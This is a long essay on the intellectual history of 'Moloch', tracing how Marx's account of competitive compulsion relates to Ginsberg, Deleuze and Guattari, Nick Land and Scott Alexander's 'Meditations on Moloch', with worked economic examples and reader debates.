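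The poem also contains no theory for him to borrow. Ginsberg describes what Moloch destroys, but he doesn't explain why people keep serving it, and he doesn't describe competition between businesses. Marx's potters could explain that they couldn't shorten the working day because they would lose customers to their rivals. Whatever Ginsberg had learned from Marx, he gave his readers an image of a whole civilisation as one monstrous person, and they had to look elsewhere for an explanation of how it worked.

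### How Deleuze and Guattari changed Marx

Land took more of Marx's theory, but he worked from a version already altered by two French writers, the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst and left-wing activist Félix Guattari. They published *Anti-Oedipus*, their book on capitalism and mental life, in 1972.

Its title refers to Freud, who traced desire to the family and to a child's longing for what it cannot have. Deleuze and Guattari argued that desire is productive and does not begin with something missing. They wrote of "desiring-machines", meaning any parts that connect and make something flow, such as a baby's mouth and a breast, or a worker's hand and a lever. On this view, desire is as much a part of the economy as of the mind, and it doesn't belong to anyone in particular. A history of capitalism therefore no longer has to centre on human beings with fixed needs.

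Deleuze and Guattari's history of capitalism follows Marx more closely. In older societies, custom ties land, goods and people to one another. A peasant cannot sell his field because it belongs to his family line, and he owes part of the harvest to a lord. Capitalism replaces these ties with prices. As in Marx, it begins when owners of money meet workers who have lost their land and have only their labour to sell. Deleuze and Guattari also quote the passage on self-expanding value from the fourth chapter of *Capital*, where Marx introduces M–C–M′.

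They called the loosening of old ties "deterritorialisation" and the creation of new ones, which also happens in capitalist societies, "reterritorialisation". A factory may draw a villager away from his clan and lord, for instance, while the state gives him a nationality and teaches him to distrust foreign workers. Mackay and Brassier (2011) explain in their *Editors' Introduction* to Land's collected writings that Land adopted this analysis. He thought trade could dissolve tribes and nations altogether if the family and the nation-state did not hold it back.

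Two of Deleuze and Guattari's changes to Marx weakened his reasons for expecting capitalism to end. Marx wrote that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself, because its growth lowers the rate of profit and brings on crises. They accepted this but argued that capitalism survives by moving the barrier further out each time it gets there. They also argued that automated machinery produces a surplus of its own, whereas in Marx's theory only labour does. If they were right, capital would depend less on workers as automation advanced, and workers would have less power to stop capitalism.

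This left them unsure what a revolutionary should do. They considered whether poor countries should withdraw from the world market, then asked whether it might be better to go further in the direction of the market and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credited to Nietzsche. Both men remained on the left, and the book does not develop the suggestion into a programme.

### Capital as an artificial intelligence

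Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, and his early essays were still recognisably left-wing. In "Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest" (winter 1988–89), he argued that capitalism has to force poor workers into the labour market while keeping them at a distance. He saw South African apartheid, which kept black workers in separate territories, as the plainest example of this and as a model of the modern nation-state. He expected a militant feminism to bring the system down. Mackay and Brassier refer to "Land's Marxism" in this period. *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (Eruditorum Press, 2016), a book on the online far right, describes him as "steeped in the Marxist tradition".

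Even then, Land wanted to extend the forces that capitalism had released, not to criticise them. He developed the idea in three pieces, dated here as in his 2011 collection *Fanged Noumena*: "Circuitries" (1992), "Machinic Desire" (1993) and "Meltdown", presented at a Warwick conference in May 1994. In them he mixes philosophy with science fiction and seldom argues in an orderly way, so any step-by-step account is partly a reconstruction.

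The reconstruction can start from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback when it turns the heating off because a room is too warm. In positive feedback, a change causes more of itself, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound rises to a howl. M–C–M′ is positive feedback because the gain from each round is added to the sum that starts the next.

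An invented example shows what happens when an owner spends the gain on machines that can calculate. A shop makes £100,000 a year in profit, and its owner spends £10,000 of it on software that sets prices. The software raises profits to £120,000, so he buys a better version that also chooses the stock. Later versions choose the suppliers and decide whom to hire. He approves every purchase because each one pays for itself and his competitors are doing the same. After some years he makes no important decisions, although he never decided to give up control of the shop.

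Land saw the whole history of capitalism as a process of this kind. In his account, the intelligence that emerges is capital itself, not a program that somebody designed, and people supply its materials until it can do without them. In "Machinic Desire" he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. He called people's defences, from the state to the individual self, the Human Security System. "Meltdown" describes the end of the process as the "dissolution of the biosphere into the technosphere", a line that the philosophy blog synthetic zerØ was still quoting in 2017.

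An invasion from the future is a fiction if taken literally, but it can be read more modestly as the claim that earlier steps make sense only in light of what they lead to. Elster's objection to Cohen then applies to Land too, since showing that a development helps to bring about machine intelligence does not explain why it happened. Land does have a mechanism in positive feedback and competition, which require no foresight. But these explain only why firms keep growing and automating. They don't show that the result is one intelligence with a direction of its own rather than many firms with good software.

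Land's later writing makes this difficulty more obvious. 421's *Nick Land* quotes his claim in *Crypto-Current*, his text on Bitcoin, that "Capital is essentially capitals, at war among themselves". This is close to Marx, who also thought that capital exists only as many competing capitals. In a footnote, Land says Marx saw that capitalism constantly destroys its own arrangements, and he singles out the *Communist Manifesto* for its starkness. He objects that Marx treated this as a contradiction that would destroy the system, whereas Land thinks it is how the system survives.

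Land therefore kept much of Marx's description of capitalism but reversed his judgment of it. Marx also had reasons to welcome capitalism's growth, and said in an 1848 speech that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the revolution. But Land wanted the growth without the society of free individuals that Marx expected to follow. In the 1990s he called for "ever more uninhibited marketization of the processes that are tearing down the social field". According to Mackay and Brassier, this outraged Marxists in particular.

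Anyone who took the idea from Land in this form would have got a version much closer to Marx than Ginsberg's monster is. It still has the circuit of capital and owners who serve it without being in charge, but it leaves out Marx's claim that unpaid labour is the only source of profit, and with it any role for the working class.

### From capital to Gnon

Land left Warwick in 1997 or 1998 (accounts differ) and later moved to Shanghai. His next large audience was the neoreactionaries, an online movement that wanted to replace democracy with something like monarchy or the rule of a chief executive. Its main writer was the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Land's long essay "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) is mostly a commentary on Moldbug. Like writers on AI, Moldbug had little to say about Marx. Eruditorum Press, which thinks Moldbug's arguments often run parallel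 to Marx's, counted 113 mentions of Marx in more than a million words of the blog but found no sustained discussion of him.

One of Land's contributions to the movement was the term Gnon. The American Declaration of Independence appeals to the laws of "Nature and of Nature's God". Land changed the phrase to "Nature or Nature's God" and reversed its initials. Eruditorum Press quotes his definition of Gnon as "no less than reality, whatever else is believed". The word was useful because the movement included both atheists and conservative Christians, who disagreed about whether God exists but could agree that some customs work and others ruin the people who follow them, whoever made the rules.

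In Alexander's summary, Land thinks people should conform to Gnon. In Land's view, societies that support those who could not survive alone, or help the poor in ways that lead them to have more children, ignore the laws of nature and will decline as a result. This resembles Malthus's argument against Godwin, which Marx had rejected. Land had thus moved from a theory about one economic system to a claim about every society, and a reader who knew him only through Gnon would have had little reason to think of Marx.

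### What Alexander had read

The most specific but least secure evidence of contact is a comparison of two versions of "Meditations on Moloch", both dated 30 July 2014, made by an anonymous user of a text-comparison website. One version begins with Alexander's reading for the month, which was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ginsberg's poem and "On Gnon" by Nick Land. He says he had read "three totally unrelated things" at the same time and that they began to look like parts of one idea. The other leaves this out and begins with the poem, as the essay now does online.

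The version with the reading list is probably the earlier one. In a passage about people who punish one another, it has "if you don't" where the sense requires "if they don't". The other version has the correct wording, and writers correct such slips more often than they introduce them. Still, anyone could have typed the missing opening, and the comparison isn't conclusive without an archived copy of the original post.

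The published essay is enough to show that Alexander had read Land. Alexander devotes its fifth part to Gnon, names Land as the source and says he has been reading Land's blog. He writes that he has "such mixed feelings about Nick Land", who he thinks got almost everything right but missed the orthogonality thesis. This thesis, from Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have worthless goals. Land rejected it. He expected a growing intelligence to drop the goals people had given it and pursue its own growth, much as capital does in Marx's formula M–C–M′.

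Some of Land's older theory may therefore have reached Alexander through this dispute, in a form that was about machines and no longer mentioned labour or profit. Nothing in the essay suggests that Alexander had read Land's work from the 1990s. By then Land had little interest in promoting that work. *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!* (Pelotas Rios, 2025) quotes him in 2012 dismissing his early texts as belonging to "another life".

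Alexander was even more generous to a second neoreactionary, who wrote as Warg Franklin. Franklin had divided Gnon into four forces: capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas. Alexander wrote that these were the processes he had been describing, and that he perhaps agreed with Franklin more than he ever had with anyone. He then explained why he thought Franklin's remedy, a well-ordered society behind strong walls, would fail against outside competitors.

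This makes it hard to argue that Alexander left people out whenever their politics might embarrass him. Crediting neoreactionaries exposed him to criticism. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards later asked whether he was "a little too friendly" to Land's view, which they described as a kind of social Darwinism. The edit that shortened the opening is also weak evidence of caution, because it removed Bostrom's name as well as Land's and kept the long discussion of Land.

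But stigma may work differently on the left and the right. Alexander had published a very long rebuttal of neoreaction in 2013, so his readers already knew where he stood and could take his praise as fairness to an opponent. He had no similar rebuttal of Marxism to protect him. He may also have found right-wing heretics interesting and communists merely wrong, in which case Marx's association with the left could have kept him out of an essay that readily included Land. Showing this would require a left-wing author whom Alexander had read as closely as he had read Land, and whose ideas he used without saying so.

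## The argument of "Meditations on Moloch", and how far Moloch resembles capital (July 2014)

The essay takes Moloch's name from Ginsberg and some of its gloom from Land, but its argument comes from neither and is mostly game theory. Alexander opens the argument with a scene from the *Principia Discordia*, the scripture of a joke religion. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another. She asks what is wrong with that if it is what they want. He replies that everybody hates it, and she says that they should stop, then. Alexander asks why they can't, and who keeps a system going if everyone hates it.

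Alexander's answer is Moloch, though he adds that nobody literally believes in the demon. He personifies the system to show how little it resembles a person, since no one in it decided on the result. His disclaimer makes clear that the personification is figurative, whereas Marx's readers still argue over how literally he meant "automatic subject".

His first illustration is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give himself strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. If anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, everyone else must kill him. Each person obeys because he expects the others to kill him if he doesn't, and they would do it because they fear the same. They would all be better off if they stopped together, but nobody can safely stop first.

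### Fourteen traps

The essay then gives fourteen more examples. The first ten involve fierce competition: the prisoner's dilemma, the dollar auction, fish farms that share a lake, rats on a crowded island, capitalism, parents who outbid one another for houses near good schools, the spread of farming, arms races, cancer, and local governments that cut taxes to attract businesses. Capitalism is the fifth example, and the essay spends less space on it than on the rat example.

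In a dollar auction, the two highest bidders both pay what they bid, but only the higher one gets the dollar. Someone who has bid 90 cents and is outbid at $1 will lose 90 cents if he stops, but only 10 cents if he wins at $1.10. He therefore bids again, and so does his rival. Each bid may be sensible even if somebody ends up paying $10 for a dollar.

In the last four cases, something external, usually social stigma, limits the competition, but people still waste resources. Students compete for places at prestigious colleges whether or not they will learn anything there. Scientists keep using weak methods because strict ones produce fewer exciting results. Officials preserve subsidies to companies whose donations they need, and members of Congress please their own districts in ways that harm the country. Alexander cites polls in which 9% of Americans liked Congress, while 62% of those who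 could name their own representative approved of him or her.

In nearly every case, he says that nobody inside the system can fix the problem, but that somebody with what he calls a god's-eye view, who could see and command everyone, would fix it easily.

### The fish farms

The third case is the most precise. Alexander took it from a long critique of libertarianism he had written about two years earlier and later republished as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand companies each own an identical fish farm on one lake, and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers the profit of every farm, including its own, by $1 a month, so a thousand polluting farms earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700.

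Then a farmer called Steve switches off his filter. He saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. In general, if *k* farms switch off their filters, each of them earns $1,000 − *k* and each of the others earns $700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Profit without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit of the whole lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
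| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

Whatever the others do, a farmer who switches off his filter gains $299, and the farmers together lose $700. Steve earns more than he did at the start as long as fewer than 300 filters are off. Once 400 are off, he asks everyone to sign a pact. All of them sign except Mike, who now earns $999, and the others soon begin to copy him. Alexander concludes that the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and use force against anyone who doesn't filter. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because the waste drifts across the boundaries.

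If a pact took effect only when all thousand farmers had signed, Mike would have no reason to refuse, because refusing would leave him with nothing, like everyone else. He would still have a reason to cheat after signing, so the farmers would need a court or an inspector.

*[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* gives the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada as a real example, which Alexander thought strict government quotas could have prevented. Canada had set quotas for years before it closed the fishery in 1992, but it set them too high. A government with the power to limit fishing can still fail to protect the fish if it misjudges their numbers or gives in to the fishermen.

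The same document is good evidence of whom Alexander was arguing with. In it he wrote that he met a great many libertarians and hardly any Stalinists, so he had never needed a reply to them. In the essay he calls the fish farms something like the core of his objection to libertarianism. A writer trying to persuade people who trust markets will use the economics they already accept. This could explain much of Marx's absence from the essay without assuming that Alexander was ignorant of Marx or afraid of being associated with him.

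### The general principle

Alexander generalizes from these cases to the multipolar trap, in which competitors gain an edge by giving up something they all value. Those who refuse fall behind and eventually disappear. Once everyone left has given it up, no one has an edge, and someone finds the next thing to sacrifice. Alexander thinks this can continue until nothing is left to give up.

"Meditations on Moloch" describes rats living on an island that can feed ten thousand of them. While food is plentiful, they make art. After the island fills up, one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of its members starve. Some generations later, no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

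The rats, the fish farmers and the country of electric shocks are in different kinds of trap. The fish farmers all survive, and they would gladly turn their filters on again if a king forced everyone to. On the island, no artistic rats are left to regret the loss, as in Hardin's argument about people with a conscience having fewer children. In the country of electric shocks, nobody gets ahead of anyone else by obeying, and the system could end quickly if enough people came to believe that the rest were about to stop. The same belief would not clean up the lake, because a farmer who was certain that the other 999 would filter could still gain $299 by not filtering. A remedy for one kind of trap may therefore be useless against another, though the essay calls them all Moloch.

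### What holds the traps back

If nothing had interfered with such competitions, people would have been reduced to bare subsistence long ago. Alexander gives four reasons why this hasn't happened, and thinks only the last could continue to hold.

The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the few animals that find it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and breed. Alexander thinks people now live in a similar period, which Hanson calls the dream time.

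Physical limits are the second restraint. A slave owner who starved his slaves to save money would get less work out of them. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that many ancient masters paid their slaves or let them buy their freedom because whipping is a poor way to get skilled work. The nine months of pregnancy also limit how many children a family can have.

The third is that competitors often win by giving people what they want. The owner of a coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept. Alexander describes how easily this can fail. The owner may find a pesticide that raises his yield but makes his customers sick without their knowing why. A baby boom may leave five people competing for each job. Or someone may invent a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, and then the owner no longer has to offer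 the pickers anything. Alexander says that none of this requires greedy owners. He adds in a parenthesis that Marx understood this very well, though he claims to know very little about Marx.

Customers who found out about the pesticide might still be unable to stop it. In *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a million people each pay Wanda's Widgets $100 a year, while her competitor charges $150. Wanda does something appalling that brings in an extra $10 million a year. If a customer switches to the competitor, the customer pays $50 more a year and Wanda loses $100. She has a reason to stop only if more than 100,000 customers leave, and each customer would do better to stay and let the others boycott her.

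Alexander trusts one restraint, coordination, which he reduces to an agreement and some way of enforcing it. Governments enforce agreements with laws and police, and students do so on a small scale by shunning cheats. But officials compete for votes and promotion, so governments fall into traps of their own. He suggests that only a monarch, having already won every competition, escapes them. This is doubtful, because a king depends on generals and officials who could replace him. Alexander himself worries that the man in charge may turn out to be someone like Stalin.

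He expects technology to weaken all four restraints. Drugs could keep slaves working without sleep, and robots need no sleep. If people can copy minds, the population can grow as fast as they can build hardware, which will use up the spare resources. Once a robot can do everything a person of a given intelligence can do, better and for less money, nobody has a reason to employ that person. People without wages have little to spend, so companies can also stop caring what they want as customers. He allows that a few robot owners might benefit.

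He is less certain about coordination. The internet helps people organise, but some of its users are building ways to trade that no government could trace or stop. In any case, no coalition could enforce an agreement against a superintelligence more powerful than all its members combined.

### The Gardener

Alexander writes that the opposite of a trap is a garden, where one gardener decides what grows. A garden in a single country would fail for the same reason as Warg Franklin's walled society, so he concludes that the Gardener has to govern the entire universe and want what humans want.

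Alexander's candidate is a machine that can design better machines. Following Bostrom, he supposes that it could improve so quickly that it would leave everyone else permanently behind. It could then suppress all competition, including competition for its own position. If it shared human values, people could keep art, love and science without putting themselves at a competitive disadvantage.

He describes two ways this could go wrong. The first is the outcome that LessWrong's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky feared, in which a superintelligence pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, and uses up everything else for it. The second is Hanson's economy of copied minds, which Alexander regards as a nightmare although Hanson does not. If several machines reached superintelligence together, they would bring back the trap on a larger scale.

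The builders also face a trap before any Gardener exists to help them, because a company that spends an extra year checking its machine's values may come second. Alexander does not explain in the essay how they would avoid this, although he describes this sort of problem at length.

A writer at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, soon recommended the essay in a post called *Moloch* and said the institute might do some research on the idea. The name was still in use in October 2025, when Batu El and James Zou called a paper on language models that compete for audiences "Moloch's Bargain", as the blog Language Log noted in *"Moloch's bargain"?*.

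### Moloch and capital compared

Alexander's list of traps includes examples from cancer cells and rats, which have no markets, so it gives a better reason than Ginsberg's poem for not equating Moloch with capitalism.

| | Moloch | Capital in Marx's sense |
|---|---|---|
| What drives it | Any rivalry in which giving up a shared value brings an advantage | The aim of turning money into more money, which competition forces on each owner |
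| What is selected | Whoever sacrifices most, whether a cell, a firm or a state | Owners who reinvest, and methods that produce more cheaply |
| What grows | Competitiveness, with no lasting lead for anyone | Value, along with the scale of production |
| Who gains | Nobody in the long run | Owners, from the unpaid labour of workers |
| How old it is | At least as old as evolution | A few centuries |
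| What ends it | A single power with human values | Workers who take control of production |

Moloch most resembles capital in the fifth of Alexander's cases, about a man who runs a clothing sweatshop at a very small profit. He may want to pay his workers more, but he would then have to raise his prices, and he would lose his customers to rivals and go bankrupt. Many of the rivals may feel as he does, but none can raise wages without an ironclad guarantee that the others won't undercut him. Staffordshire pottery owners told the government much the same in 1863, and Marx, like Alexander, did not blame the individual owner.

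Alexander's sweatshop owners need only a way to trust one another in order to raise wages, but Marx's employers, besides being under pressure from competition, share an interest in keeping wages low. In the example Marx uses to explain surplus-value, a worker adds six shillings of value in a day and receives five in wages, which leaves his employer one. If every employer raised wages to five shillings and sixpence at once, none would lose customers to a rival, but each would lose half his surplus. A binding agreement among these employers might therefore keep wages down as easily as raise them.

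Capital can also grow when nobody gives up a shared value. Marx supposes that a worker makes 12 articles in a twelve-hour day, which sell at a shilling each. Of those 12 shillings, six pay for materials and five for wages, which leaves the employer a surplus of one. One employer then finds a method that doubles output to 24 articles, each worth ninepence by Marx's count of materials and labour. He sells them at tenpence to win customers. A day's sales now bring in 20 shillings, of which materials take 12 and wages five, so his surplus rises to three. His rivals then have to adopt the method to survive, the price falls to ninepence, and his surplus falls back to one shilling.

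So far this resembles a multipolar trap in that everyone has had to change and no one has kept the advantage, but nobody has lost anything and the articles are cheaper. If workers live on these articles, as they do on food or shirts, the cost of keeping a worker also falls. In Marx's example, it falls from five shillings to three. The worker can still buy what he bought before, and every employer's surplus rises permanently from one shilling to three. Competition has made the owners richer as a class, although each of them competed only to beat the others or keep up with them.

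The two accounts also differ about the past. Alexander thinks farming displaced hunting and gathering because farmers could outcompete foragers, even if foragers lived better. He treats his traps as being as old as life, with technology loosening the restraints on them over time. Marx wrote that capitalist production dated, historically speaking, "only from yesterday", and that it had needed help to get started, including English laws that tried to lengthen the working day from the fourteenth century. For most of the eighteenth century, many workers could live for a week on four days' wages and saw no reason to work the other two. Employers competed then as well, but they could not yet demand the worker's whole week. In Marx's account, the compulsion that a later sweatshop owner would take for granted began at some point in history and may therefore end.

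Marx also invoked Moloch outside his passages on compound interest, in the inaugural address he wrote in October 1864 for the International Working Men's Association, the first of the Internationals. In a passage reprinted as *Marx's Address for the International, 1864*, he mocked the claim that limiting working hours would ruin British industry, and compared that industry to a vampire living on children's blood. He added that the old religion of Moloch had murdered children perhaps once a year, and even then "Moloch had no exclusive bias for the children of the poor".

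Alexander ends his essay with child sacrifice too. His Moloch always offers the same bargain: "throw what you love most into the flames, and I can grant you power." The person who accepts it sacrifices something of his own, as a fish farmer does when he ruins the lake he depends on. In Marx's version, the factory owner gains power by sacrificing other people's children.

Both men want to replace a blind process with a deliberate one. In the same address, Marx contrasted the "blind rule" of supply and demand with production "controlled by social foresight", which he called the political economy of the working class. Alexander's Gardener is a machine that would plan for everybody. But Marx expected the people harmed by the system to do the planning, and thought they could win that role because owners needed their work. Alexander expects robots to take the work, so he has no such group to rely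 on and has to hope that the machine's values are good.

### How perfect is competition?

*Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), by the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, went through Alexander's fourteen cases and found that people mostly escape the traps, with Congress as an exception. Mowshowitz noted that employers don't often pay as little as the law allows. The United States complained for years that its allies in Europe and Japan spent too little on defence, which would not happen in an all-out arms race. Local governments pass rules that businesses dislike, and scientists have started to expose bad statistics in their own fields.

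Zvi thinks the people who despair are treating every rivalry as perfect competition. In economics, that means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical goods, complete information, no transport costs and no barriers to entering or leaving. Such competition drives the price down to the cost of making one more unit, so a firm that spends money on anything its customers don't pay for will fail. In the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, he accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except the quality people were competing on. Since much of what people value still exists, he concludes that real competition is imperfect.

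His conclusion is right, but he concedes too much to Alexander in his premise. In the textbook model, perfect competition eliminates excess profit, not wages. Customers benefit from low prices, and an employer who is short of workers has to pay what other employers would. Wages fall to subsistence only if there are always more people than jobs. Malthus thought births would maintain that surplus of workers, and Marx thought machines would. In Alexander's coffee story, the surplus comes from a baby boom or a robot. The pickers are in danger because someone or something can replace them, and that could happen even if the plantation had only two or three competitors.

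Several items on Zvi's list also depend partly on the law. Food inspectors, for example, help keep poison out of coffee, and Alexander himself counts this kind of coordination as a restraint. Zvi also agrees with Alexander about the distant future, conceding that none of these escapes would work against an artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as people across most tasks. But he objects to people who talk as though it had already arrived. He also suspects that people often give up what they value to impress others who have done the same, rather than to become more efficient, though he says he has not yet justified that claim.

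Another blogger, who answered the essay almost line by line, thought people could escape its traps if they were 95% selfish instead of 100%. In the country of electric shocks, someone could tell his family over dinner that the rules are absurd. They would not kill him, and the idea could spread from one trusted group to the next. Rival firms also find ways out. Many PayPal staff worked hundred-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com, until the two companies merged in 2000. Makers of cathode-ray tubes, facing falling demand for old-fashioned televisions, formed a cartel to cut production together.

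These are real cases of coordination, but a cartel protects its members from competition by making their customers pay more. A defender of Marx could use the example, because it shows that owners can cooperate when other people bear the cost.

The same blogger raised a sharper doubt, that the sweatshop owner may not care about his workers. Such an owner has no coordination problem, because he is already getting what he wants. An outsider cannot tell an owner who can't pay more from one who doesn't want to. The potters' petition suggests that some owners were constrained by competition, but 26 firms in one trade are not evidence about owners everywhere.

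Marx can answer some of these objections better than Alexander can, but others less well. He can explain why working conditions did not become as bad as possible, because he described at length how workers helped to force the Factory Acts through Parliament. He also noted that the physical condition of the workers those laws covered had greatly improved. In 1859 and 1860, when the cotton trade was booming, some manufacturers offered their spinners higher pay for overtime. The spinners jointly refused to work more than 60 hours a week, whereas Mill had expected such agreements to fail because too many workers would take the extra money.

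Marx also doesn't need perfect competition to explain why owners seek more. He compared competition to the apparent motions of the planets, which make sense only to someone who knows their real motions. A monopolist can turn £100 into £110 for the same reason a potter can. But without rivals, he could also stop there and live on the £10, as the second clothmaker tried to do, without being ruined. If he carries on, it is because he wants to. The weaker competition is, the more Marx has to rely on the greed of individual owners, which he had tried to leave out of his explanation.

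Evidence about present-day firms also matters more to Marx's argument than to Alexander's. Alexander's darkest claim is about what happens as technology approaches its limits, so he can accept that most employers today pay more than they must and still expect competition to remove that freedom eventually. Marx was describing an economy that already existed, and if owners in it can often pay more or grow more slowly without losing their businesses, he overstated how far competition compels them.

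## What Scott Alexander wrote after reading about Marx (September–October 2014)

In the Moloch essay, Alexander had claimed to know very little about Marx. About six weeks later, he reviewed *Marx: A Very Short Introduction*, by the philosopher Peter Singer, on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander wrote that he had hoped for a sympathetic portrait of a man whom his own society treated as a monster, but he finished the book thinking that Marx was "even worse than I thought". One passage did impress him, and his comments on it are the most direct evidence of whether the idea of Moloch owes anything to Marx.

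### The insight he had been looking for

Singer uses traffic to explain what Marx thought was wrong with the liberal idea of freedom. Fifty thousand people in a suburb can each drive to the city or take the bus. They all drive because they don't want to wait for the bus, and the traffic is so heavy that ten miles takes an hour. If they all took the bus, the ride would take twenty minutes. Nobody forced them to drive, but none of them wants the traffic.

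Commuting can create the same dilemma as Mill's nine-hour day. Suppose a trip by car takes 60 minutes on crowded roads and 20 on empty ones, and the bus always takes ten minutes longer because passengers have to wait for it. Each person saves ten minutes by driving, whatever the others do, so everyone drives and spends 60 minutes on a trip that would take 30 if they all took the bus.

Singer adds that capitalism produces a society that no one has chosen, "not even the capitalists". Alexander wrote that he had "spent about fifteen years of my life looking for" this insight. Since discovering libertarianism, he had felt that something important was wrong with it but couldn't say what. He had worked it out only in the previous year or so, and had not fully written it up until the Moloch essay.

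He also remembered reading Marx's prediction when he was younger that capitalists would ruin each other through competition, whether they wanted to or not. He had dismissed it because that had not happened, and had missed the general point behind it.

Alexander therefore knew something about Marx when he came up with the idea. But he did not knowingly borrow it, since he remembered the passage as a mistake, and most of the economics in his essay came from other people. The argument he rejected may still have stayed in his memory and helped him later, though probably not even he could tell whether it did.

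Anish, a reader who defended Marx in the comments, suggested that Marx's best ideas had become so common that people no longer noticed them. Alexander agreed this was possible. If so, Marx might have influenced him indirectly. This is hard to test, because economists had spread much the same idea without Marx's help.

Other readers saw the connection too. One, writing as Multiheaded, called socialism "a direct assault upon Moloch". Kaj Sotala, who had co-written a survey of proposed responses to the risks of AI, said that Singer's book had improved his opinion of Marx. He had often heard that capitalists were evil, and was pleased to learn that Marx thought they were trapped like everyone else. At least one person working on AI risk therefore knew of the parallel by September 2014, and anyone who read the comments could have learned of it.

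### Who had the idea first?

Alexander concluded that Marx had only "sort of had it", partly because the idea was not original. He pointed out that people already understood the tragedy of the commons in 1833, that Malthus had written about similar problems before Marx was born, and that Mill had explained the principle twenty years before *Capital*.

He is right about Lloyd and Malthus, but Mill preceded Marx by much less than twenty years, if at all. In December 1847, a few months before Mill's *Principles* came out, Marx gave lectures to German workers in Brussels, which he published in 1849 as *Wage Labour and Capital*. In them he explained that manufacturers have to keep buying better machines because their rivals copy each improvement.

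Marx's version also adds repetition to the older examples, because each round of competition between his manufacturers forces them into another. Mill's workers end up at ten hours and stay there. Alexander's traps are more like Marx's version than Mill's, since the competitors in them keep finding something else to sacrifice. In any case, it can be useful to cite someone who was not the first to have an idea.

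### One example or a general pattern?

Alexander also suspected that Marx had come across one useful example without seeing the pattern, because Singer had made up the traffic story instead of quoting Marx. This is weak evidence. Singer was writing a very short book for readers familiar with traffic jams, and *Capital* contains real examples. Besides the potters' petition, the chapter on the working day describes London bakers who charged full price for bread and told an official inquiry that their cheaper rivals survived by adulterating the bread and "getting 18 hours' work out of their men for 12 hours' wages".

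In the same chapter, Marx describes financial swindles in which everyone knows a crash must come, but each investor hopes to take his profit first and leave the loss to his neighbour. *Technology and Socialist Strategy* (2015), an essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, treats another of Marx's examples, the "epidemic of over-production", as central to his view of capitalism. When a product sells well, every manufacturer makes more of it, until together they have made more than they can sell.

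Marx's theory of the falling rate of profit, in the third volume of *Capital*, is the closest he came to describing a trap in which capitalists harm only themselves. Suppose an employer invests £100, half in machinery and materials and half in wages. Marx thought that only labour produces a surplus, so assume the surplus always equals the wages. The employer makes £50, a return of 50%. He then finds a method that uses £80 of machinery and materials for every £20 of wages. At first he makes an extra profit because he can undersell his rivals. They copy the method to raise their own profits, but once they all use it, £100 earns only £20 instead of £50.

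In 1961, the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio showed that this conclusion doesn't follow if real wages stay the same, because a method that cuts a firm's costs at current prices cannot lower the average rate of profit when firms generally adopt it. Marxists still argue about his assumptions. But if he is right, Marx was so ready to see the pattern that he found it where it doesn't exist, which is nearly the opposite of Alexander's charge.

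Marx also stated the idea in general terms. One of Alexander's readers quoted *The German Ideology*, a manuscript Marx wrote with Engels in 1845–46, to mock its vision of a future where people hunt in the morning and fish in the afternoon. Just afterwards, Marx and Engels write that what people produce together has hardened into "an objective power above us, growing out of our control". They call this one of the chief factors in all history so far, so they did not limit it to capitalism.

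They give no rule for telling when people will be trapped, whereas Mill and Olson do. Marx also never applied the idea where it would have been inconvenient for him, such as to officials in a communist society. So "sort of had it" is a reasonable verdict, although Marx had many more examples than Alexander thought. Alexander's own ideas developed in a similar order. He published the fish farm story about two years before the Moloch essay, and so, by his own dating, before he had the insight.

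### Coordination without capitalists

Alexander's best objection is that Marx took coordination for granted. Marx regarded a factory as the product of earlier workers' labour, so in his account workers do everything and receive only part of what they produce. If coordination takes no effort, capitalists contribute nothing and removing them does no harm. Alexander answered that coordination is "just as hard to produce as linen or armaments", and that competition and free riding would continue without capitalists.

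The commenter Douglas Knight replied that coordinating people is itself labour. Most managers are employees, and they could do the same work whoever owned the company. Marx had made the same point. In *Capital*, he compares large-scale production to an orchestra, which needs a conductor, and adds in the third volume that the conductor need not own the instruments. He also mentions English cooperative factories where the workers paid the manager. So he knew that somebody has to coordinate the work inside a factory.

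Another commenter argued that coordination between factories is harder to explain. Suppose a farmer wants water for his crops and a manufacturer wants the same water to make tools. To choose between them, a planner would have to know what other factories will make with the tools and what people will want years from now. Prices carry some of this information. In *Capital*, Marx imagines free people who own everything in common and divide their work according to "a definite social plan", but he does not explain how they would draw up the plan without prices.

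Jared Harris, another reader, thought mainstream economists made the same mistake, because in their standard models prices adjust instantly and at no cost. Alexander disagreed, saying that capitalism is "a device for producing coordination" and does not assume it. He said it allocates resources well but deals with pollution terribly.

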